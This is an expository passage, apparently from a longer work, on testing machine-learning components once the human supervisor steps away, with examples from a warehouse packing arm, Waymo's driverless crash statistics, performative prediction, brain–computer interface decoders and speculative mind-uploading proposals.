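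The 0.90 correlation may not hold elsewhere. Eight systems is a small sample, and they differ in networks, sensors and training data all at once. Among the variants Aich and colleagues tested, NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well than their own measure. The simulator is also an imperfect standard. The same system's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs, and one system scored 65.89 under one set of rules and 73.86 under another.

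Recorded traffic also can't respond. If the car cuts in sharply, the recorded car behind keeps going on its original path, so a dangerous move can look safe. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the car move freely and gives it simulated camera images as it goes, but the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that open-loop tests can't measure accumulating errors, interaction or recovery. Another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react.

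Other software has the same problem. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents at LinkedIn that raised the main score on held-out data for 28 of 100 production pipelines. The project didn't include live A/B tests, so the result doesn't show whether LinkedIn's users would notice any improvement.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the component receives the live inputs and chooses an action at every step, but only the human's actions take effect. A computer stores both sets of actions for comparison. Tuttle and colleagues did something similar when they ran a sepsis model in a hospital without showing staff its scores.

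Testing the component on live input, without letting it act, can reveal problems that old recordings can't, such as a slow camera, a new type of packaging or a program that crashes after six hours. It's also safe, provided the component really has no access to the controls.

But shadow mode never shows the consequences of the component's own actions. Suppose a driving component steers two centimetres too far left at every step. A human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the component's plan is never more than two centimetres off. If the component were in control and never corrected itself, the car would be two metres off after 100 steps. Shadow mode is therefore open-loop, even though its inputs are live. Because the human does the whole job, those inputs may be even less like $d_{\text{solo}}$ than the inputs at a bench where the arm does most of the packing.

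The human and the component can disagree and both be safe. For example, the human might pass an obstacle on the left and the component on the right. To see whether the component's choice leads to trouble, engineers can start a simulator from each disagreement and let the component continue. Agreement can also be misleading, since almost any driver goes straight on an empty straight road. Counting agreement separately for turns, merges and other difficult moments is more useful.

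### Why a falling takeover rate is weak evidence

Even if the operator hardly ever takes over any more, a warehouse manager still needs the remaining tests, because the takeover rate depends on the operator as well as on the arm. If she never takes over unnecessarily, the rate is $ec$, where $e$ is again the arm's error rate and $c$ is the share of errors she catches.

| Situation | Arm's error rate | Share caught | Takeovers | Errors that get past her |
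|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2% | 95% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The arm improves | 1% | 95% | 0.95% | 0.05% |
| She tires or trusts it too much | 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The goods get easier | 1% | 95% | 0.95% | 0.05% |

Takeovers fall by about half in all three later situations. When the operator pays less attention, the arm performs no better than before and she misses ten times as many errors.

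The problem in the last row is harder to detect. Suppose the arm fails on 5.5% of awkward items and 0.5% of easy ones. If the share of awkward items drops from 30% to 10%, the overall error rate falls from 2% to 1% even though the arm hasn't improved. The error rate will go back up to 2% when the share of awkward items returns to 30%.

Engineers can estimate $c$ by secretly placing a few crooked bottles and counting how many the operator corrects. They can also inspect a random sample of the cartons she let pass and compare takeover rates separately for each type of item. These checks would show whether the arm has really improved while working beside her, but not how it performs after errors that nobody corrects.

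### How many no-takeover trials are enough?

No-takeover tests are the first to show how the component performs when no human corrects its mistakes. A replica is the best place to start, because failures there do almost no harm. At the real bench, engineers can limit the damage with dummy bottles, a low speed cap and an emergency stop. If someone presses the stop, the trial should count as a failure, or the results will leave out the worst cases. During these tests, the operator also has to stop her other work, such as removing torn packets, unless someone will keep doing it after she leaves.

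Suppose the trials are independent and the component's true failure rate is $p$. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
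| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could therefore still fail on one carton in seven. Gu and colleagues used 20 trials per task in their no-takeover tests, which is enough to compare methods roughly but far too few to show that a robot is reliable. Even the 100 successes out of 100 that Luo and colleagues reported are compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, a warehouse needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one of them fails. At five minutes per carton, 2,995 trials take about 250 hours. Even an arm with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the claimed limit, has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 cartons without a failure.

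These figures are also valid only if the trials resemble the future work. Three thousand cartons from one quiet week are weak evidence of how the arm will perform in December. Trials aren't independent if broken glass from one carton makes the next one harder, so it may be better to treat a whole shift as one trial. The result applies only to the version the engineers tested. If they retrain the arm every Sunday, each new version starts with no trials of its own.

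### Crash rates of cars without a driver

Driverless taxis probably offer the largest record of what happens after the human is removed. Alphabet's Waymo expanded its driverless service gradually. In Phoenix, it grew from about 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, driving few miles in each at first.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute of American car insurers. The comparison is difficult mainly because companies must report even tiny scrapes involving self-driving cars, while people leave many real crashes unreported.

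The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property and incidents in which the car wasn't driving itself, which left 736 crashes from several companies. Then they read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had been ordinary. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo without a driver. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

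The table gives crashes per million miles. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion miles by human drivers.

| City | Waymo, all crashes | Humans, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Humans, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
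| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The Austin figure comes from only two crashes.

Waymo's own figures now cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that the IIHS study supports Waymo's figures but can't verify results from the many miles driven since.

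### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming the average driver doesn't make a car "safe". The comparison is still relevant to whether replacing average drivers would reduce crashes, though a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard.

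Streetsblog also suspects that Waymo's small advantage in San Francisco reflects police reporting. The table supports this, since human drivers there had about half the overall crash rate of those in Phoenix but nearly the same rate of injury crashes. People in San Francisco may report fewer minor crashes, which would make Waymo look worse. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% lower than that of human drivers.

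Other differences could favor Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers can't correct for speed limit or time of day with the mileage data. About half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. The company also chooses where to operate, and its cities get almost no snow.

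Crash counts also don't measure fault. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, the researchers judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in five and possibly in five more. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure, not a mistake by the driving software.

The data are still weak for the worst outcomes. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, and Waymo had none in 50 million. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have had about a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, but at 95% confidence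 its true rate could still be as high as about 0.35 per million, above the human benchmark of 0.22 there.

### Remote staff and supervised cars

"Driverless" here means no human driver is in the car. Waymo staff can still help a car remotely, and Teoh and colleagues couldn't separate this remote assistance from remote driving because the federal data put both in one category. The crash rates therefore describe the car together with its remote staff. In the notation for the packing arm, they are results for a new team policy $\pi$ with a smaller human share, not quite for $\pi_R$. They are good evidence that the person behind the wheel can leave, but they don't show how the cars would perform without remote help.

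Of the 736 crashes, 247 happened with a driver in the car and 484 without one. About 21% and 22% of these, respectively, were or may have been serious enough to report to the police, so the two groups were similarly serious. Comparing how often supervised and driverless cars crash would require the supervised mileage, and there is no complete national record of it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a human driver was involved.

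Even with the mileage, the comparison could mislead, because companies are likely to use supervisors for new cities and untested software, and to send cars out alone where they already do well. A warehouse could avoid this problem by choosing at random which shifts the operator attends.

Waymo's results also don't carry over to other companies. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, removed its drivers too, but stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise didn't publish enough mileage for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rate.

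### When the component shapes its own data

While the operator corrects the arm's errors, they have little effect on the data. After she leaves, each version of the arm helps to create the data that the next version will learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyze this situation in *Performative Prediction*. Let $\theta$ be the component's weights, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that arises while it is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on an example $z$. Repeated retraining then works like this:

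$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A *stable point* is a version $\theta_S$ that already does best on the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere, which makes it strongly convex, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change with the weights or the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable point if

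$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

If this condition fails, there are cases where retraining never settles.

Suppose a company retrains its driverless cars every month to match the average speed of the traffic around them, and other drivers partly match the cars' speed. If the cars drive at $\theta$ mph, the traffic averages $15 + 0.5\,\theta$. With a squared-error loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$, which holds here because $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Starting at 20 mph, the cars move to 25, then 27.5, then 28.75, and approach 30. If the traffic instead averaged $15 + 1.1\,\theta$, the cars would go from 20 to 37, then to about 56, and keep speeding up until something else stopped them.

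An operator who corrects the arm's errors makes the training data less sensitive to the arm's weights. Retraining that converged while she was there may therefore no longer converge after she leaves. One remedy is to mix in older data. If half of the training data in the second traffic example came from fixed recordings, the sensitivity would fall from 1.1 to 0.55 and retraining would converge, though to a speed that partly depended on those recordings.

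A warehouse can't use the theorem to determine whether its retraining is safe. As with DAgger's guarantee, deep neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition, and nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance. A stable point can also be a bad one. If the arm packs small cartons poorly and staff start sending it only large ones, it may become excellent at packing large cartons and never learn to pack small ones.

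### What to watch after removal

Inspecting a random sample of cartons replaces the operator's labels and can also show whether the arm is getting worse. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 cartons a week and raises an alarm if at least two are bad. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If the rate rose to 1%, the alarm would sound in about 80% of weeks, but at 0.3% it would sound in only 23%. Small increases can therefore go unnoticed for a month or more. Reviewers can also check cases where the component seemed uncertain, but should leave them out of the failure-rate estimate because they aren't a random sample.

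Alarms on inputs can react faster because they don't need labels. They might track the belt's speed, the share of images with a leaning bottle, or how much several networks disagree, as in Kelly and colleagues' warning threshold. The normal range should come from the no-takeover tests, since the supervised bench had fewer leaning bottles. Each alarm also needs a low false-alarm rate. With 50 independent alarms that each go off by mistake on 1% of days, staff would get at least one false alarm on about 40% of days and might start to ignore the alarms. Input alarms would not detect that customers now expect more careful handling of tins, because the tins look the same.

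The warehouse also needs a way to return to supervision. In May 2026, according to *Data*, an article on a Tucson news site, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company didn't wait for a crash there before pausing. It could also stop freeway driving and continue the rest of its service.

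For the packing arm, engineers should decide in advance which results would lead them to bring the operator back, keep the previous version ready to install, and make sure the arm can stop without dropping what it's holding. Operators who rarely take over may lose the skill. A supervised shift every week or two would keep them in practice and provide new corrections for training. Engineers should keep the results of those shifts separate from the results of the arm working alone.

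## When the working system is a living brain

A warehouse can test the arm by running a shift without its operator, but a *brain–computer interface* can't be tested without its user, because her brain is part of the system. The interface records the activity of neurons through implanted electrodes, and a program called a *decoder* turns this activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic limb. The decoder is the component here, and its host system includes the electrodes, the screen and the user's brain. The system forms a feedback loop because the user sees where the cursor goes and changes what she does next.

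Experiments have shown a lot about how brains and decoders adapt to each other. Some writers propose machines that would take over part of the brain's work, or eventually all of it. These proposals are speculative, and the experiments support only small parts of them.

### Why a less accurate decoder can work just as well

Many neurons in the brain's motor areas fire fastest when a person or animal intends to move in a particular direction, called the neuron's *preferred direction*. In a simple decoder called the *population vector*, each neuron pushes the cursor in its preferred direction, and pushes harder the faster it fires. This works well if the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, but if many of them point the same way, the cursor drifts that way.

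Chase, Schwartz and Kass (2009), in *Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop performance*, illustrate this with two neurons, one that prefers 0° (right) and one that prefers 45°. Let $d$ be the direction in which the user aims and $p_i$ the preferred direction of neuron $i$. Leaving out constants, the cursor's velocity is

$$v = \sum_i (p_i\cdot d)\,p_i = M d, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

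If she aims straight up, the first neuron contributes nothing and the cursor moves at 45°. But she can see this and learn to aim elsewhere. To move the cursor towards a target in direction $t$, she has to aim along $M^{-1}t$, which is about 108° for a target straight above. The cursor then goes straight up, though at less than half the speed it reaches when she steers it to the right.

Another decoder, the *optimal linear estimator*, makes this correction itself. When tested on recordings, it looks far better than the population vector, because the recorded brain was not compensating for the decoder being tested.

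Chase and colleagues compared the two decoders in live use with a monkey that had 96 electrodes in its motor cortex. The monkey moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets, and control switched back and forth between the decoders. It reached every target with both, along fairly straight paths. When the researchers ran the neural activity from the population-vector trials through the other decoder, the paths came out skewed. The monkey had apparently been aiming to one side to cancel the population-vector decoder's bias, and it stopped soon after each switch to the other decoder.

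A version of the optimal linear estimator that also allowed for differences in how noisy the neurons were was better in theory but did worse in live use. Its paths varied by 7.9 mm from one attempt to the next, compared with 5.5 mm for the population vector, probably because it had more quantities to estimate from the same short calibration. In simulations, the most complete version needed about 80 rounds of calibration before its paths were as consistent as those of the simpler decoders, and the experiments never used more than five. The monkey gave up on the most complete version after a few attempts.

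In *Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control* (2009), Koyama, Chase and colleagues added a Bayesian decoder, which smooths the movement by treating sudden changes in velocity as unlikely. They first measured how well each decoder reconstructed a monkey's hand movements from recordings, then let the same monkey use the decoders live.

| Decoder | Error on recordings | Live control |
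|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | Similar paths to the optimal linear estimator, and slightly quicker to the target |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | Similar paths to the population vector |
| Bayesian | 1.01 | Paths about 10% shorter, and more consistent |

The Bayesian decoder still performed best, but the large difference between the other two disappeared. Koyama and colleagues conclude that users can compensate for a consistent bias but are much less likely to compensate for random jitter. The monkey got no extra reward for smooth movement, so it may have had little reason to correct the jitter.

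This explains how one decoder can be better on recordings and the other better in live use. The average squared error on recordings is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose decoder A has a bias of 3 mm and random errors with a standard deviation of 2 mm, while decoder B has no bias and a standard deviation of 3 mm. On recordings, A's error is $9+4=13$ and B's is 9, so B looks better. If the user learns to cancel the bias, A's error falls to 4 and B's stays at 9.

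Both studies relied on a single monkey with a lot of practice, but the review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* supports their conclusion that better predictions on recordings don't necessarily give better live control. It adds that an interface changes the user's sensory information, including her sense of where her body is.

Engineers can test some decoders on a replica of the system instead of on a person, if the replica includes a model of how the user responds to errors. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* reports such a model for three participants in a clinical trial. The model predicted how changes to the decoder's speed and smoothing would affect each person's live performance, on data that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. The researchers then used the model to design a new speed setting, which helped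 the two participants who tried it reach targets faster.

### Refitting the decoder during use

A user's behavior with a decoder differs from her behavior during the recordings, so it makes sense to collect new training data while she is using it. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the movement she intended. Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, infer it from the target. Their method, ReFIT, has two stages:

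1. A monkey moves the cursor with its arm, or watches the cursor move by itself, and the researchers fit a first decoder to the neural activity.
2. The monkey controls the cursor through this decoder. Afterwards, software rotates each recorded velocity so that it points at the target, and replaces it with zero whenever the cursor was already on the target. The researchers fit a second decoder to these corrected velocities.

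Like DAgger, this produces corrected answers for situations the learner helped create. But no expert supplies the answers, so the method has to assume that the monkey wanted to go straight to the target and stop there.

Gilja and colleagues compared ReFIT with a standard decoder in two monkeys. ReFIT at least halved the time needed to reach a target and hold the cursor on it, and achieved 75–85% of the performance of the monkeys' own arms. Much of the improvement came from stopping the cursor on the target. With the standard decoder, the cursor first reached the target almost as quickly but often overshot it, and the monkey had to bring it back.

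The refitted decoder (ReFIT) also worked in tasks it hadn't been trained on. In a session of more than 90 minutes with targets anywhere on the screen, one monkey took an average of 710 milliseconds per target with ReFIT and 519 with its arm. The other monkey had to steer around a barrier, and succeeded in 75% of attempts with ReFIT and 77% with its arm.

Gilja and colleagues attribute these gains to both refitting and a second change. ReFIT also includes the cursor's position in its model, because neurons respond to position as well as to intended velocity. Performance remained stable on 280 test days, as late as 4.4 years after surgery, but the researchers trained a new decoder each day. The result therefore shows that the electrodes and the method kept working for years, but not whether a fixed decoder would have.

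*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding* describes similar training for a man with paralysis. He first tried to move his fingers in time with a hand on a screen, and the researchers used the data to train an initial neural network. He then controlled the virtual fingers himself, and the researchers refined the network by treating movements away from the targets as errors.

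In both studies, the researchers chose the targets and therefore knew the right answers. Everyday use is harder because when a woman moves a cursor to the left of her screen, the software can't reliably determine whether she meant to. It could label the whole movement as aimed at whatever she eventually clicks, but some of those labels would be wrong if she changed her mind halfway. Success with set targets therefore doesn't show that a decoder could keep itself calibrated in daily life.

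### How much of the skill is in the brain

The brain adapts to the decoder while the decoder is being trained. Gilja and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers shuffled which neuron was which, so the decoder's output no longer related to the monkeys' natural arm movements. The monkeys learned to use it with practice. The decoder stayed fixed, so the improvement must have come from the animals.

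This kind of learning benefits from a stable decoder, which seems to be a reason not to refit. Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, note that it is sensitive to changes in the system, such as a change in which neural activity controls the cursor. They tested whether the brain could still learn while the decoder was adapting, and report that it could. Performance improved, the skill lasted, and the brain's ordinary control of movement interfered with it less. Adapting the decoder also influenced which patterns of neural activity the brain developed.

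A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of learning can share the work. Suppose a cursor veers off by an angle $e$. After each session, the user corrects a share $a$ of the error by aiming differently, and the engineers correct a share $b$ by adjusting the decoder. Then

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-a-b)\,e.$$

If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, an error of 10° shrinks to 6°, then to 3.6°, and eventually disappears. By then the user has supplied 7.5° of the correction and the decoder 2.5°. Someone else who aimed straight at the target with this decoder would miss by 7.5°, even though its first user controls it perfectly.

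Two learners can also interfere with each other. If each corrects the whole error at once, then $a+b=2$ and the cursor swings from 10° on one side to 10° on the other and never settles. Engineers could avoid this by making smaller adjustments or by keeping the decoder fixed while the user learns.

So part of the skill is probably in the brain and would be lost with it. This is an inference from how brains and decoders learn, because these experiments didn't measure what would remain without the original brain. The question matters a great deal for a device meant to continue its user's thinking without her, but hardly at all for a cursor, which nobody needs once its user is gone.

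### Moving a mind onto an artificial cortex

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe such a device, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that they call an *exocortex*. It would work with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as closely as the brain's two halves work with each other. As the biological cortex aged and died, the exocortex would take over its functions until the person existed only in the exocortex. Sotala and Valpola consider this a more plausible way to move a mind onto a computer than some other proposals, but they call the process hypothetical and leave many practical details to future experiments.

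Their argument has three parts. The first is that most of the cortex seems to process information using variations of one general method. When surgeons redirected signals from the eyes of young animals to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed visual representations. Adults can also learn to see, in a limited way, through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. If the cortex does work this way, engineers could build an exocortex without first working out hundreds of separate methods.

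The second part concerns attention. In a theory called *biased competition*, rival interpretations of the input compete within each area of the cortex, and signals from other areas influence which one prevails. As a result, many areas come to represent the same object or event. Sotala and Valpola argue that an exocortex would take part in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections with the cortex for each to influence the competition in the other. Each would have to learn what the other's signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or even years.

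Finally, long-term memories already move within the brain, forming in the hippocampus and gradually becoming established in the cortex. When people lose parts of the cortex slowly, the remaining tissue can also compensate. Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex could gradually acquire a person's memories and abilities in the same way, without her noticing where her thinking took place.

The experiments behind this argument show living tissue adapting to new inputs or taking over from other living tissue. None shows an artificial device acquiring a person's memories. Sotala and Valpola also acknowledge that the adult cortex is less adaptable than a child's. For example, an adult who loses the area for color vision may never see colors again.

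The number of connections is another obstacle. The bundle of fibres between the halves of the brain has 200–250 million, and Sotala and Valpola estimate that joining two minds would take at least millions. Devices in 2012 had hundreds. Sotala and Valpola think closing this gap is a matter of scaling up existing technology, but making millions of tiny connectors that last for decades inside a living brain may be a different kind of problem from making hundreds.

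An exocortex would also replace only the cortex. The rest of the brain helps control movement, form memories and keep the body alive, so engineers would have to replace those functions too or keep that tissue healthy. Sotala and Valpola point to early work on artificial replacements for the hippocampus and the cerebellum. They suggest that someone whose cortical functions had moved to the exocortex while the rest of her brain stayed biological would count as a partial upload.

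### Predicting neural activity and writing it back

In a related proposal, the artificial part would be a neural network that learns to predict what a person's neurons are about to do. Electrodes would record the neurons to train the network and write its predictions back into the brain as small electrical pulses. Supporters hope the brain would come to use these pulses as it uses signals from its own tissue. Artificial networks can be much faster than neurons, so the person might think faster, and more and more of her thinking might take place in the machine.

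A device with 3,000 channels would reach only about one in 27 million of the brain's 80 billion neurons. Supporters reply that the brain and the network would both learn, so the brain could learn to send useful information through the few channels it has, much as two artificial networks can learn to cooperate if engineers train them together. The decoder experiments offer some support for this, since monkeys learned to control a cursor with a few dozen neurons. But moving a cursor in two dimensions requires far less information than sharing a train of thought.

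Supporters have also made a rough estimate of how much data the network would need. It assumes that learning to predict the brain takes as much data as the language model GPT-3 learned from, or about $5\times10^{12}$ bits. If each of 3,000 channels records ten times a second whether a neuron is firing, the total is 30,000 bits per second, and

$$\frac{5\times10^{12}}{3\times10^{4}} \approx 1.7\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}.$$

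The published estimate gives this as 17 years, but it is about 5.3 years of continuous recording. Seventeen years would be right for recording about seven and a half hours a day. The error matters less than the assumption about GPT-3, which is little more than a guess. Text contains whole sentences, whereas recordings from a few scattered neurons might be more like single pixels from a film, and even an unlimited amount of such data might not be enough to predict the next scene.

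Once the network starts stimulating the brain, even accurate predictions might not show that it has learned how the brain behaves. If the network predicts that a neuron will fire and then makes that neuron fire, the prediction comes true regardless. A sepsis alert can confirm itself in the same way if it prompts a doctor to order treatment and the treatment is then counted as evidence of sepsis. Engineers could avoid this problem by withholding the pulses at random moments and scoring only the predictions made then.

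*Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* describes a small artificial network that exchanged signals with neurons in monkeys, forming a closed loop. A computer simulation based mostly on data from before the researchers closed the loop reproduced the timing of the neurons' activity within it. Measurements taken outside the loop can therefore be informative about activity inside it when they include the brain's response to stimulation. However, the researchers ran the simulation after the experiments, and it reproduced short-term patterns of firing, not a skill or a thought.

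Nobody knows which learning rule the network should follow, either, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain selects which connections to strengthen after a success or a mistake. A network trained only to predict firing might copy a person's present habits without learning from new experience as she would.

### Replacing parts of a digital brain

*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, also proposes replacing a brain part by part, but the brain is a digital reconstruction with no living tissue connected to it. The essay is inspired by an older idea, in which someone models a single neuron until the model predicts it accurately, replaces the neuron with the model, and moves on to the next.

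The proposal responds to a shortage of data. Researchers may have recordings of single neurons from one mouse, a wiring diagram from a second and measurements of overall brain activity from a third, with no data at all for some regions. The essay therefore suggests dividing the reconstruction into one module per region. Each module would learn from the available data on its own region and pass summaries of its activity to the others. The modules would also train together to reproduce whole-brain measurements, such as electrical activity at the scalp.

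Researchers could then replace the learned modules one at a time with more realistic simulations as scans and theories improved. The remaining learned modules would fill the gaps. To reconstruct a particular person, researchers would start from a model trained on many brains and scan only the regions that best distinguish that person from others.

The advantage of a digital host is that researchers can copy it, test a new module and undo the change if it fails. But a more accurate module could still make the whole reconstruction worse, just as the better depth model made one of Wu and colleagues' pedestrian detectors worse. Researchers would therefore need to test the whole reconstruction after each replacement.

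The essay openly skips many details of how to train the modules together. To keep the problem manageable, it also leaves out true two-way connections between regions. This may be a serious omission if thought depends on regions correcting each other. A reconstruction could also match every available measurement and still differ from the person in unmeasured ways.

*WBE and DRL*, on the same website, discusses a less ambitious use of brain data. Developers could train an ordinary neural network partly on brain recordings or eye movements, so that it learns some of the ways people in general process information. The aim is a more capable network, not a copy of anyone, so developers can test it on its tasks without the people who supplied the recordings.

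### When the tissue stops working

An exocortex would face the most extreme version of the problem at the packing bench. All of its training would have taken place alongside living brain tissue that supplied its inputs and corrected its mistakes. Once that tissue died, mistakes the tissue used to catch, such as the wrong name for a face, would carry over into the person's next thoughts.

The tissue's signals would also stop. An exocortex that had learned to recall a holiday when certain neurons fired might still contain the memory but never receive the signal that triggers its recall. A network trained to predict those neurons' activity would lose both its input and its training target, so it couldn't use either to learn to work without the neurons.

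Gradual loss could help. If the tissue died over many years, most of the brain would still be there to correct the exocortex after each small change, much as a warehouse might withdraw its operator one task at a time. Signals from the eyes and ears could continue if engineers connected them directly to the device. Gradual loss is probably the best reason to think the proposal could work in principle, but in the last stages the exocortex would still have little or no living cortex to learn from.

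The nearest equivalent of a no-takeover test would be to silence a small area of cortex temporarily and see whether the person could still do what that area normally does. This could be dangerous, and success would be hard to interpret because healthy tissue elsewhere, rather than the device, might be compensating. Researchers could repeat the test with the exocortex switched off to find out which was compensating. But even if the device passed for every area separately, the rest of the living brain would still have been working during each test.
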